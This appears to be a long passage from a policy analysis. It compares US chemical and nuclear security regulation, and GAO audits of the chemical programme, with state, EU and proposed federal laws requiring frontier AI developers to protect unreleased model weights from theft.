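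The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details of its orders confidential but lists the kinds of change they required: more patrols and guard posts, stronger guard forces, new barriers, vehicle checks further from the plant, closer work with police, and more thorough background checks. It then wrote the orders' requirements into a general rule, which took much longer. It proposed the rule in October 2006, extended the comment period twice, and gave existing plants until 31 March 2010 to comply, eight and a half years after the September 2001 attacks. The previous rules had not been significantly revised for nearly 30 years.

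This is fairly good evidence that a regulator can get every company in an industry to upgrade its plans within three years. But the NRC had advantages that a new AI regulator would lack. Every plant already held a licence that the NRC could change by order, and NRC staff already knew the sites. Also, the approvals established only that the plans contained the measures the NRC had ordered.

Cyber security measures took longer to put in place. The February 2002 order included some cyber requirements, which the 2009 rule replaced with a separate and more demanding section, 10 CFR 73.54. Licensees had to submit a cyber security plan within 180 days of the rule taking effect. Most plants finished implementing their plans around the end of 2017, roughly eight years after submitting them. According to the 2026 proposal, all operating plants have now fully implemented theirs.

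Nuclear cyber security plans protect the computers and networks that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Their main aim is to stop an attacker from making the plant malfunction, so they are a weaker precedent for protecting model weights than their name suggests. Licensees have reported cyber events through the ordinary safety and security channels and have never used the special procedure for reporting them to the NRC. Counting only reports made under that procedure would therefore give a total of zero, even though cyber events occurred.

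### Where the threat is theft

Part 73 has stricter theft rules for sites that hold a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20% uranium-235. The formula is

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium),

and a site reaches the threshold at 5,000. Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is enough, and so is two kilograms of plutonium. The NRC calls this a Category I quantity. According to the text that CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, reproduces, the duty to protect it also covers companies that ship, receive, import or export it, so protection follows the material between sites.

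Guards who miss thieves on their way into a vault can still stop them at the fence on their way out, whereas a defence against sabotage has failed once the saboteurs reach a reactor's last working pump. The NRC also takes some account of how hard an object is to carry. Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium and would otherwise fall under the strictest theft rules, but in 2009 the NRC decided that reactors using it did not need to follow all of them, because the fuel assemblies are so large and heavy.

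The rules for Category II, the middle category, show how security requirements can become outdated. The NRC wrote them in 1979 for quantities of material that pose a lesser but still serious theft risk. After 2001, studies by the NRC and other agencies identified weaknesses that these rules did not address. The NRC ordered extra measures at fuel facilities with Category I material, and even at those with the less sensitive Category III material, but never developed additional measures specific to Category II. Only research reactors and similar sites held Category II quantities at the time, and the NRC dealt with them by letter.

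The gap now matters more because many developers of small reactors want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. The 2026 proposal would require sites with Category II quantities to detect theft promptly, delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk, and analyse their own weaknesses. The NRC could add or remove measures for an individual site. It believes that existing Category II licensees already meet the new objectives through their approved plans, so the change would mainly affect new licensees.

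### The case for easing the rules and the case against

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." The NRC's proposal, published in June 2026, would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout Part 73 and move many prescriptive details into voluntary guidance.

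| Subject | Current rule for power reactors | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | The licensee sets the number and may rely on police |
| Lighting | A prescribed level | Any technology that can detect and assess intruders at all times |
| Clear zones beside barriers | Required | Optional, if detection works without them |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |
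| Credit history | Checked at first access and again later | Checked at first access only |
| Supervisor's review of each worker | Every year | Every year only if the supervisor seldom sees the worker |
| Audits of the access programme | Every 24 months, or 12 for contractors | Every 36 months, or 24 for contractors |

A plant that complies with today's rule would not have to change anything. A plant that wanted the new flexibility could rewrite its plan through the 50.54(p) process, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would check the rewritten plan by inspection. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry.

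Under the proposal, new reactor designs could be exempt from much of the regime. A licensee would look for "achievable" target sets, those that the attackers in the design basis threat could defeat and whose loss would irreversibly cause a release above set radiation doses. If it found none, even without counting on guards, alarms or operators to intervene, it would be exempt from the rest of 73.55, although duties such as cyber security would still apply where relevant. If it found none only because it counted on such measures, it would have to maintain them but could limit its security programme accordingly. The eCFR shows a similar exemption already in 10 CFR 73.100, an alternative for advanced reactors, and the proposal would open that alternative to more applicants.

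The exemption is reasonable in principle, because armed guards add little if no attack within the design basis threat can cause a serious release. But that judgment depends on the threat the NRC assumes when it licenses the plant. If the NRC later adds attackers or heavier weapons to that threat, as it did in 2003, a plant built without room for guards may be hard to adapt.

Other rules are moving the same way. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a proposed licensing route that would make security by design one of its criteria. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three unfinished rules meant to strengthen security for spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because of the executive order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's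 *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the NRC's own dates of 12 January 2027 for the final security rule and 26 January for the microreactor rule.

Supporters argue that the old rules prescribe outdated methods. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, complained that they reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Lighting is an example, since a modern sensor can detect a person in the dark better than a guard can in dim light. McGuire wrote on behalf of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, that the flexible framework would handle these reactors' security responsibly without needlessly limiting their use. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had backed an earlier proposal to let plants take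 account of police help.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues against the new rules. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, believes their aim is simply to save reactor owners money. He objects most to requiring guards only to prevent a radiation release above set doses, when the current rule requires them to prevent significant damage to the reactor core. Lyman warns that the change would allow an attack to release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC answers that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Both can be true, because the new rule could allow such a release even if existing plants continued to do more than it required. Lyman does welcome the tighter theft rules for HALEU.

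Lyman also doubts that local police could replace trained guards on site, given their other duties, slower arrival and lighter equipment. This is partly a matter of timing. If *D* is the time it takes to detect the attackers, *R* the time responders need to intercept them, and *A* the time the attackers need to finish, the defence can work only if

*D* + *R* < *A*.

Suppose attackers need 12 minutes to succeed and the alarm sounds after one. Guards who need four minutes would arrive in time, but police who need 20 would be too late unless stronger barriers delayed the attackers by more than nine extra minutes. Some new plant designs might provide that delay, but it would be much harder to show at an older plant whose builders did not plan for it. A plant that wanted to rely entirely on outside forces would need the Commission's prior approval.

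The proposal's biggest weakness may be how much it demands of the NRC. With fewer fixed requirements, more depends on mock attacks and on inspectors' ability to judge a defence as a whole, such as whether a plant with seven guards and better cameras is as safe as one with ten. Yet the NRC recently abolished the security office it created after 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) had recommended integrating and streamlining the agency's security and enforcement functions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people,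 the ones best able to make such judgements.

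## What AI laws require for the security of model weights

The US state laws on frontier AI leave much more to the company than CFATS and the NRC's rules do. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased model weights. No official has to decide whether that protection is good enough. The European Union's AI Act does require adequate security, but the developer is the first to judge what is adequate.

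### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

The state laws descend from SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have made developers write a "safety and security protocol". It would also have made them put in place reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access, appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. That standard was loose, but the state could have argued in court that a developer's defences fell short of it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version in which a new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers' risk assessments. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation database, developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026 and would have had to give the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

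Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was the legislature's second attempt. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes it as "very light-touch", much narrower than its predecessor, and reliant on transparency to keep developers accountable. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* shows that an amended draft that summer still used the older term "protocol". The final text replaced the protocol with the frontier AI framework. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

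New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaces the original text with one very close to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. Developers must register with the state from January 2027. Starting a year later, they must also have a framework and an annual audit.

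### Who has to write a framework, and about what

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They require a framework only from a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Although its weights would be just as useful to a thief as a larger company's, it does not have to explain how it protects them.

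The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Another is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. This is the nearest the law comes to a benchmark, but the developer chooses which standards to adopt.

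The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same subjects. It is slightly stricter in one respect, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them. Illinois uses California's wording.

None of the three laws defines "unreleased". It could describe the weights of a model that the public cannot yet use, or any weights that the developer has not given out. The difference matters because most leading developers sell access to their models without giving out the weights. On the narrow reading, a developer could stop describing how it protects a model's weights once customers can use the model. A developer could argue for that reading, but the wider one fits the text better. The laws use a separate word, "deploy", for making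 a model available to others, and the legislatures could have written "undeployed models" if they had meant the narrow reading.

A developer does not need permission to change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a safeguard before explaining why. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, must apply for a licence amendment before making its security plan less effective.

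### When a theft has to be reported

The three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration (copying them out) only if death or bodily injury results. If a developer discovers in March that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, it does not have to report the theft under that heading. If someone uses the copy in June to carry out an attack that injures people, the duty begins once the developer learns of the connection. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

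By then the report is of little use in responding to the theft. A report in March would be more useful, because the state could still warn other developers about the method and federal agencies could look for the copy. The annual summaries that the states plan to publish will also show little about how often weights are stolen, because most thefts would not count.

New York's earlier text was broader than the amended version, which adopted California's definition. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the earlier text as covering events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the compromise or release of model weights. Under that wording, a developer might have had to report a theft before anyone was hurt.

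### What the Illinois auditor examines

California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. Both states require the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and the measures against them, but Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers are only describing their own policy and have no duty to be audited. A summary by another law firm, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats Illinois' audit requirement as part of a shift away from relying on developers' own documents.

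The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer, from 2028, to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

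The audit covers the duties in the act's framework section, including the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. If the framework requires two people to approve every transfer of weights, the auditor can check the transfer records to see whether two people did. That check is useful, but if the framework requires only one approval, no statutory standard requires a second. The act also does not require anyone to test the defences by attempting a theft. An auditor could recommend stronger defences, but would be reporting on compliance, not on whether the defences would stop a capable attacker.

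The auditor may also lack the expertise to judge weight security. The act requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", which is not the same as expertise in computer security or espionage. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. They suggest that firms which already audit cybersecurity could learn about AI safety over time. Such firms might be the better choice for auditing weight security.

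State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report, and even on request the act gives them access only "with redactions". SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the whole report.

### What a broken promise costs

In each state, only the attorney general can enforce the main duties. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to a legal alert by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both expressly penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and Illinois also penalises one that skips its audit. Neither state gives people harmed by a violation a new right to sue.

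These laws therefore contain both penalties in Coglianese and Lazer's model: one for failing to plan and one for failing to carry out the plan. The sums are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the laws cover. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering that a developer has left out a promised measure, the expected fine for a first violation is

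0.1 × $1 million = $100,000.

A developer that cared only about the fine would leave out any security measure that cost more than the expected fine. The Illinois audit could raise that figure by making violations more likely to be discovered. If it raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected fine would be $500,000 for a first violation and $1.5 million for a later one. These probabilities are illustrative, and customers and investors would also react to a finding that the developer had misled them. An attorney general might also count each missing measure as a separate violation. Even so, serious weight security can cost many times these amounts.

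The states have less power than the older regulators over whether a company may operate. DHS could close a chemical site, and a nuclear plant cannot run without a licence. New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer does not need good security to file one. The stated civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

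### The European duty and RAND's security levels

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls in this category. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the act sets no minimum revenue. The duty continues after the provider puts the model on sale, so the American uncertainty about "unreleased" does not arise.

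The act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they meet the act's requirements, and those that do not must show this another way.

Under the code, a provider sets a "security goal" specifying which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. The provider must also consider the model's current and expected capabilities when setting the goal. It then adopts measures to meet the goal. The code lists some, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and background checks on people who could access the weights. As under CFATS, the provider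 can substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

RAND's scale helps in judging how demanding this goal is. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker that RAND asked its experts about. A system at a given level can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker. The budgets roughly indicate what an attacker in each class could spend on one operation.

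| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with about $1,000 and several days | Ordinary precautions, such as passwords and software updates |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working alone, with about $10,000 and several weeks | The normal good practice of a well-run technology company |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider, with the equivalent of ten experts, $1 million and several months | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, close monitoring and a programme against insiders |
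| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, $10 million and a year | Much stricter isolation, and hardware that protects the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and help from government security agencies |

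The attackers listed in the code correspond roughly to SL3. A provider that expects a foreign state to try to steal its model would have to aim for a higher level, but the provider is the first to judge whether that threat exists, and a higher level costs it more. The NRC makes the equivalent decision for nuclear companies, although its design basis threat also largely leaves out foreign states.

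The code sensibly exempts providers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The provider gives its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The office can examine the framework but does not have to approve it before the provider releases a model. Under the code, the provider should also test its security, for example through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If someone steals the weights in a serious breach, the provider must make a first report within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one has been hurt.

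The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. At the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be €30 million, which would make many more security measures worth their cost than the American fines would. The Commission may find it harder to prove that a provider's protection was inadequate, because the provider knows its own systems far better and the act contains no figure to compare them with.

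### What applies across the United States

No federal statute imposes a general duty to protect model weights. The nearest requirement is in defence procurement. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and insider threats, and to include the framework in its contracts. The government can refuse to buy from a developer with poor security, but a developer that does not want defence work can ignore the framework.

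Other federal efforts are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to press reports, the accord is not legally enforceable.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a stronger proposal, the FRONTIER Act. It supplies the legislative text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares that earlier draft with the state laws, reports that the draft would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day.

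The bill would address two of the weaknesses in the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights, even if no one is hurt. Under the bill text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, licensed outside bodies would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has complied.

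The proposed benchmark for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor guide to security, though it may suit deciding whether to release a model. An assessor would have to estimate the chance of a theft and the resulting harm, then weigh both against benefits such as medical research. A very useful model could pass with weak protection, even though its usefulness is one reason someone would steal it. A benchmark that specified the kind of attacker the security must stop would be easier to apply.

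A federal law could displace some state duties. Illinois will let a developer meet a designated federal standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard includes equivalent audits and incident reporting. Federal politics could also work against state regulation. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

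### The AI laws beside the older regimes

The rules differ most clearly in who makes each decision. The table combines the three states where their rules agree, and the European column covers providers that have signed the code.

| Question | CFATS | NRC rules | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the threat? | DHS, through its risk models and tiers; the site then assessed its own weaknesses | The NRC, in the design basis threat | The developer, within the law's definition of catastrophic risk | The provider, but its goal must cover non-state outsiders and insiders |
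| Who approves the plan? | DHS | The NRC | Nobody | Nobody in advance; the AI Office can review it |
| Who tests it? | DHS inspectors checked the measures at the site | NRC inspectors, with staged attacks by a mock adversary | No test of the defences is compulsory; in Illinois an auditor checks compliance | The provider, with outside reviewers in some cases |
| What sanction follows? | A fine or an order to stop operating | Fines and orders affecting the licence | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
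| Can the firm change the plan alone? | No; it had to carry out the plan DHS approved | Only if the change does not make the plan less effective | Yes; it must publish and justify a material change within 30 days | Yes; it must send the update to the AI Office |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights. The American state laws require less than this suggests, because a developer only has to describe its measures and then follow that description. A frontier developer with a weak framework can therefore comply with all three laws, whereas a chemical site with a weak security plan could not get approval.

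### Whether the law should set a level

SB 53 can be criticized for not requiring adequate security. A developer could write that it keeps its weights on password-protected servers and reviews the list of users once a year. If it did so and described its other practices truthfully, it would meet the law's requirement on weight security, even though a professional hacker might get in within weeks. The legislature seems to have understood this. In its findings, it states that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". But the law does not require developers to reach any particular level of security.

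One objection to a fixed standard is that it would soon be out of date. The NRC's outdated Category II rules and DHS's unrevised list of chemicals support this to some extent. AI companies change their systems much faster than chemical warehouses do, so a statute that named a particular form of encryption or limited the number of servers could soon require the wrong thing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, McGuireWoods notes, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

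This is a good argument against a statutory list of measures, but a much weaker one against a standard that names the attacker. A standard such as "able to stop a criminal group with $1 million" would need revising as criminals acquired better tools, but a developer could meet it with whatever methods worked best that year. The NRC can already revise the threat that nuclear plants must defend against without prescribing every change to their defences. SB 1047's standard of reasonable protection could also have changed with the technology, though it would have left developers less certain of what they had to do.

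Supporters can also reply that publication makes a developer's promises enforceable, even when it doesn't improve the security policy itself. Before these laws, a developer that abandoned its policy might have faced little more than embarrassment. Now it has to follow its framework, and a material false statement about compliance is also a violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

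Holding developers to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that no more than 40 people can read its weights, and another writes that it restricts access according to business need. If each gives 60 people access, the first has plainly broken its framework, while the second may have a defence. The more exact promise is better for the public but riskier for the company. New York's requirement for detail should limit this problem, and a good Illinois auditor may complain about wording too vague to check, but a developer can still write a detailed framework that commits it to little.

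A required level of security would correct that incentive only if someone competent could judge whether a developer had reached it. Chemical and nuclear regulators had inspectors for this. A state attorney general who had to prove that a developer fell short of SL3 would depend on hired experts, and the developer would hire its own. This makes it easier to defend California's decision to impose a duty that its officials can enforce without specifying a level of protection. That decision would be harder to defend in a state that also had qualified assessors. Illinois will require developers to pay for outside auditors from 2028, but it does not set a security level for those auditors to check against.

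## What audits and scores showed about the chemical programme

Illinois's audits of AI developers have not yet begun, but auditors examined CFATS for most of the programme's existence. GAO used mostly DHS records and interviews to check whether the department was running the programme properly. Its reports are therefore much better evidence of how DHS performed as a regulator than of how well a particular site was protected against theft.

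### The leaked memo and the backlog

In November 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect, DHS had not approved a single site security plan. The director of the division that ran CFATS admitted this in an internal memo that leaked to the national media that December. According to GAO's summary, the director also complained that the division could not hire people with the right skills, had made plan reviews too complicated, and had not yet developed a way to inspect sites for compliance. GAO reviewed the division's response in July 2012 and thought it was heading in the right direction, but considered it too early to judge results.

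The flexible standards caused part of the trouble. DHS had given its reviewers no guidance on comparing different combinations of security measures, so they used the standards as a checklist, which the memo described as contrary to the spirit of the law. The EU's AI Office could face the same difficulty when it decides whether a developer's security is "adequate".

DHS twice changed how it reviewed security plans. From late 2011, reviewers considered how a site's measures worked together, but specialists took turns reviewing each plan before passing it to a single quality reviewer. Officials estimated that they authorised about 60 plans this way before concluding that they could not keep it up. In July 2012, they began having the specialists review each plan at the same time and returning it as soon as someone found a problem. Officials called this a "quantum leap", but they had kept no data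 on the old methods, so nobody could measure the improvement.

For its April 2013 report, GAO compared the number of plans waiting with the speed at which DHS expected to approve them. DHS had approved only 18 plans between July and December 2012, but officials expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. About 3,120 plans were waiting:

3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, or 6.5 years

3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months, or about 8.7 years.

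GAO estimated that it would take 7 to 9 years to work through the security plans awaiting approval. The estimate left out about 900 sites that did not yet have a final risk tier. It also left out the compliance inspections that would follow approval, which GAO thought would bring the total to 8 to 10 years. Officials hoped to reach 50 plans a month, which would have cut the wait to a little over five years, but GAO did not use that rate because it was unsure when or whether they would reach it.

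DHS did much better than expected. By April 2015 it was approving 80 to 100 plans a month and had 929 waiting, a backlog GAO expected it to clear in 9 to 12 months. DHS reported in December 2016 that it had cleared the backlog, according to GAO's 2019 testimony to Congress. DHS had sent smaller inspection teams, phoned sites in advance, let inspectors help staff edit their plans during visits, and reused documents for companies with several sites. About 600 sites had also left the programme by April 2015, which shortened the queue.

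The original estimate was reasonable given the pace officials then expected, but it is a poor guide to how long a new regulator must take. It does show how long a law can require security plans before anyone enforces them. Until DHS approved a site's plan, inspectors had no approved measures to enforce there, so an attacker in 2012 would have faced whatever security the owner had chosen to install.

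Approval speed is also an incomplete measure of review quality. DHS went from approving about three plans a month to 90, but GAO did not re-examine a sample of plans to check whether the later reviews were as thorough. The improvements GAO lists could plausibly have saved time without lowering standards, since a phone call before a visit takes little time and avoids wasted trips. But a regulator under pressure to clear a backlog might also accept weaker plans, which would raise the approval figures in the same way.

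### Errors in the risk ranking

The 2013 audit also examined how DHS decided which sites were most dangerous. GAO found that DHS left threat out of its theft model, treated every site as equally vulnerable, and used five-year-old threat data for the 10% of tiered sites that it rated for release or sabotage. Officials had not realised the data was out of date, even though the department updated the figures every year for a grant programme. DHS also counted only human casualties, although its own rule referred to critical economic assets too.

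In 2011 DHS learned that wrong data in the release model had put some sites in the wrong tier. It lowered the tier of about 250 sites, and about 100 of them then left the programme. In October 2012 officials found that they had left population density out of the calculation for about 150 sites outside the continental United States, including some in Alaska and Puerto Rico. They expected this error to affect only two sites, both of which already had a tier for other chemicals.

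DHS commissioned a peer review in 2013, which made 44 recommendations, and began applying a new model in late 2016. The resulting changes give some idea of how unreliable the old ranking had been. GAO reported that of the 3,500 sites in a tier by February 2018, 265 were new to the programme, 889 had reported before without receiving a tier, and 1,345 had changed tier. Another 430 sites had lost their high-risk status. By subtraction, only about 1,000 of the nearly 2,800 previously tiered sites kept their tier.

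Some of these sites had changed their chemical stocks, so errors in the old model do not explain every move. DHS attributed other moves to better estimates of the harm an attack could do. Hundreds of sites had probably spent years meeting the wrong level of security, or had not been required to write a plan when they should have been.

Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, tested the new model for DHS and finished in January 2017. Such a test can establish that a model calculates what its designers intended and that its assumptions are sensible. There had been too few successful attacks to test the ranking against outcomes.

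### The sample of 475 Top-Screens

For its July 2015 report, GAO tested whether sites had correctly reported their Distance of Concern, the radius within which a toxic cloud from the site could seriously injure or kill people. DHS used this distance to estimate how many people a deliberate release would kill. Sites calculated the distance themselves with an online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and entered the result in the Top-Screen. DHS verified the result only for sites it had already judged high-risk.

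GAO drew a simple random sample of 475 from the 36,811 sites that had filed a Top-Screen by January 2015. In the sample, 91 sites had reported a toxic chemical above the threshold quantity. For each one, GAO entered the chemical, quantity and terrain into the same tool and compared the result with the distance the site had reported. GAO took the chemical and quantity from the site's own filing, so the test could detect a wrong calculation but not a falsely reported quantity.

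The headline finding was that more than 2,700 sites, or 44% of an estimated 6,400 with a toxic release threat, had misreported the distance. These numbers are the lower ends of GAO's ranges. The footnotes give its best estimates with 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated by a method that captures the true number in 95% of samples.

| Estimated number of sites | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound |
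|---|---|---|---|
| Held a toxic chemical above the threshold | 6,409 | 7,749 | 9,092 |
| Misreported the distance | 2,798 | 4,173 | 5,822 |
| Reported too short a distance | 1,213 | 2,384 | 4,129 |
| Possibly in the wrong risk category | 2 | 85 | 543 |

The 44% comes from dividing one lower bound by another:

2,798 ÷ 6,409 ≈ 44%.

The best estimates give

4,173 ÷ 7,749 ≈ 54%,

which implies that about 49 of the 91 sites had made an error. Dividing two lower bounds does not generally produce a valid lower bound, but here it comes out about right. The standard formula for a sample of 91 gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, or a range of 44% to 64%. The headline was therefore cautious, and the body of the report does say "at least 44 percent". But the summary page drops the "at least", and anyone who read only that page would have thought that a minority of sites got the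 distance wrong, when GAO's best estimate was a small majority.

By the best estimates, about 57% of the errors made the site look less dangerous than it was. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia reported a distance of 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the area at risk was about seven times as large as the reported distance implied.

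Some of these errors may have come from reusing figures calculated for accidental releases. When a site reports to the EPA about such releases, it may count dikes, drains and enclosures that would contain a spill. DHS told sites to leave these out because it was asking about a deliberate release. A site that copied its EPA figure into the Top-Screen would therefore have reported too short a distance. GAO did not establish how many sites did this. DHS officials had said that they did not check sites' answers partly because the sites were familiar with the EPA tool.

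DHS and GAO disagreed about whether the errors mattered. DHS recalculated the risk of the 91 sampled sites and found one that might be in the wrong category. That gives an estimate of 85 sites nationally, with an interval from 2 to 543. DHS called the impact "extremely minimal" and pointed to the low end of the interval, while GAO pointed to the high end. One case in a sample is too few to settle the disagreement, and GAO had no access to the tool DHS used to find it.

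DHS also argued that a site's later vulnerability assessment would correct any mistake, but it dismissed 80% of sites on the basis of the Top-Screen alone, before they completed one. The assessment could therefore catch a site that overstated its danger, but not one that understated it enough to be dismissed. The same asymmetry will arise under any law that uses a company's own description to decide how closely officials examine it.

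The department largely fixed this problem. Its new Top-Screen, introduced in October 2016, calculates the affected area automatically, and officials reassessed existing filings and identified 158 sites that could cause the greatest harm. Between October 2016 and February 2018, DHS rejected 1,956 Top-Screens from 1,799 sites, according to GAO. Most had common errors, such as omitting how a chemical vulnerable to theft was packaged for transport. GAO's random sample had tested only a figure about toxic releases, so there is no comparable estimate of how often sites misdescribed chemicals that could be stolen, although most tier assignments were based on the risk of theft.

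### Sites that never reported

A sample of Top-Screens gives no information about sites that did not file one. In 2013 DHS compared its list of sites with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 that seemed to be missing. GAO reports that 1,571 of them had already filed, 361 said they were exempt, and 374 did not file for other reasons, such as having closed. The remaining 1,056 should have reported but had not. By April 2015, DHS had rated only 24 of these as high-risk and had yet to decide on 44.

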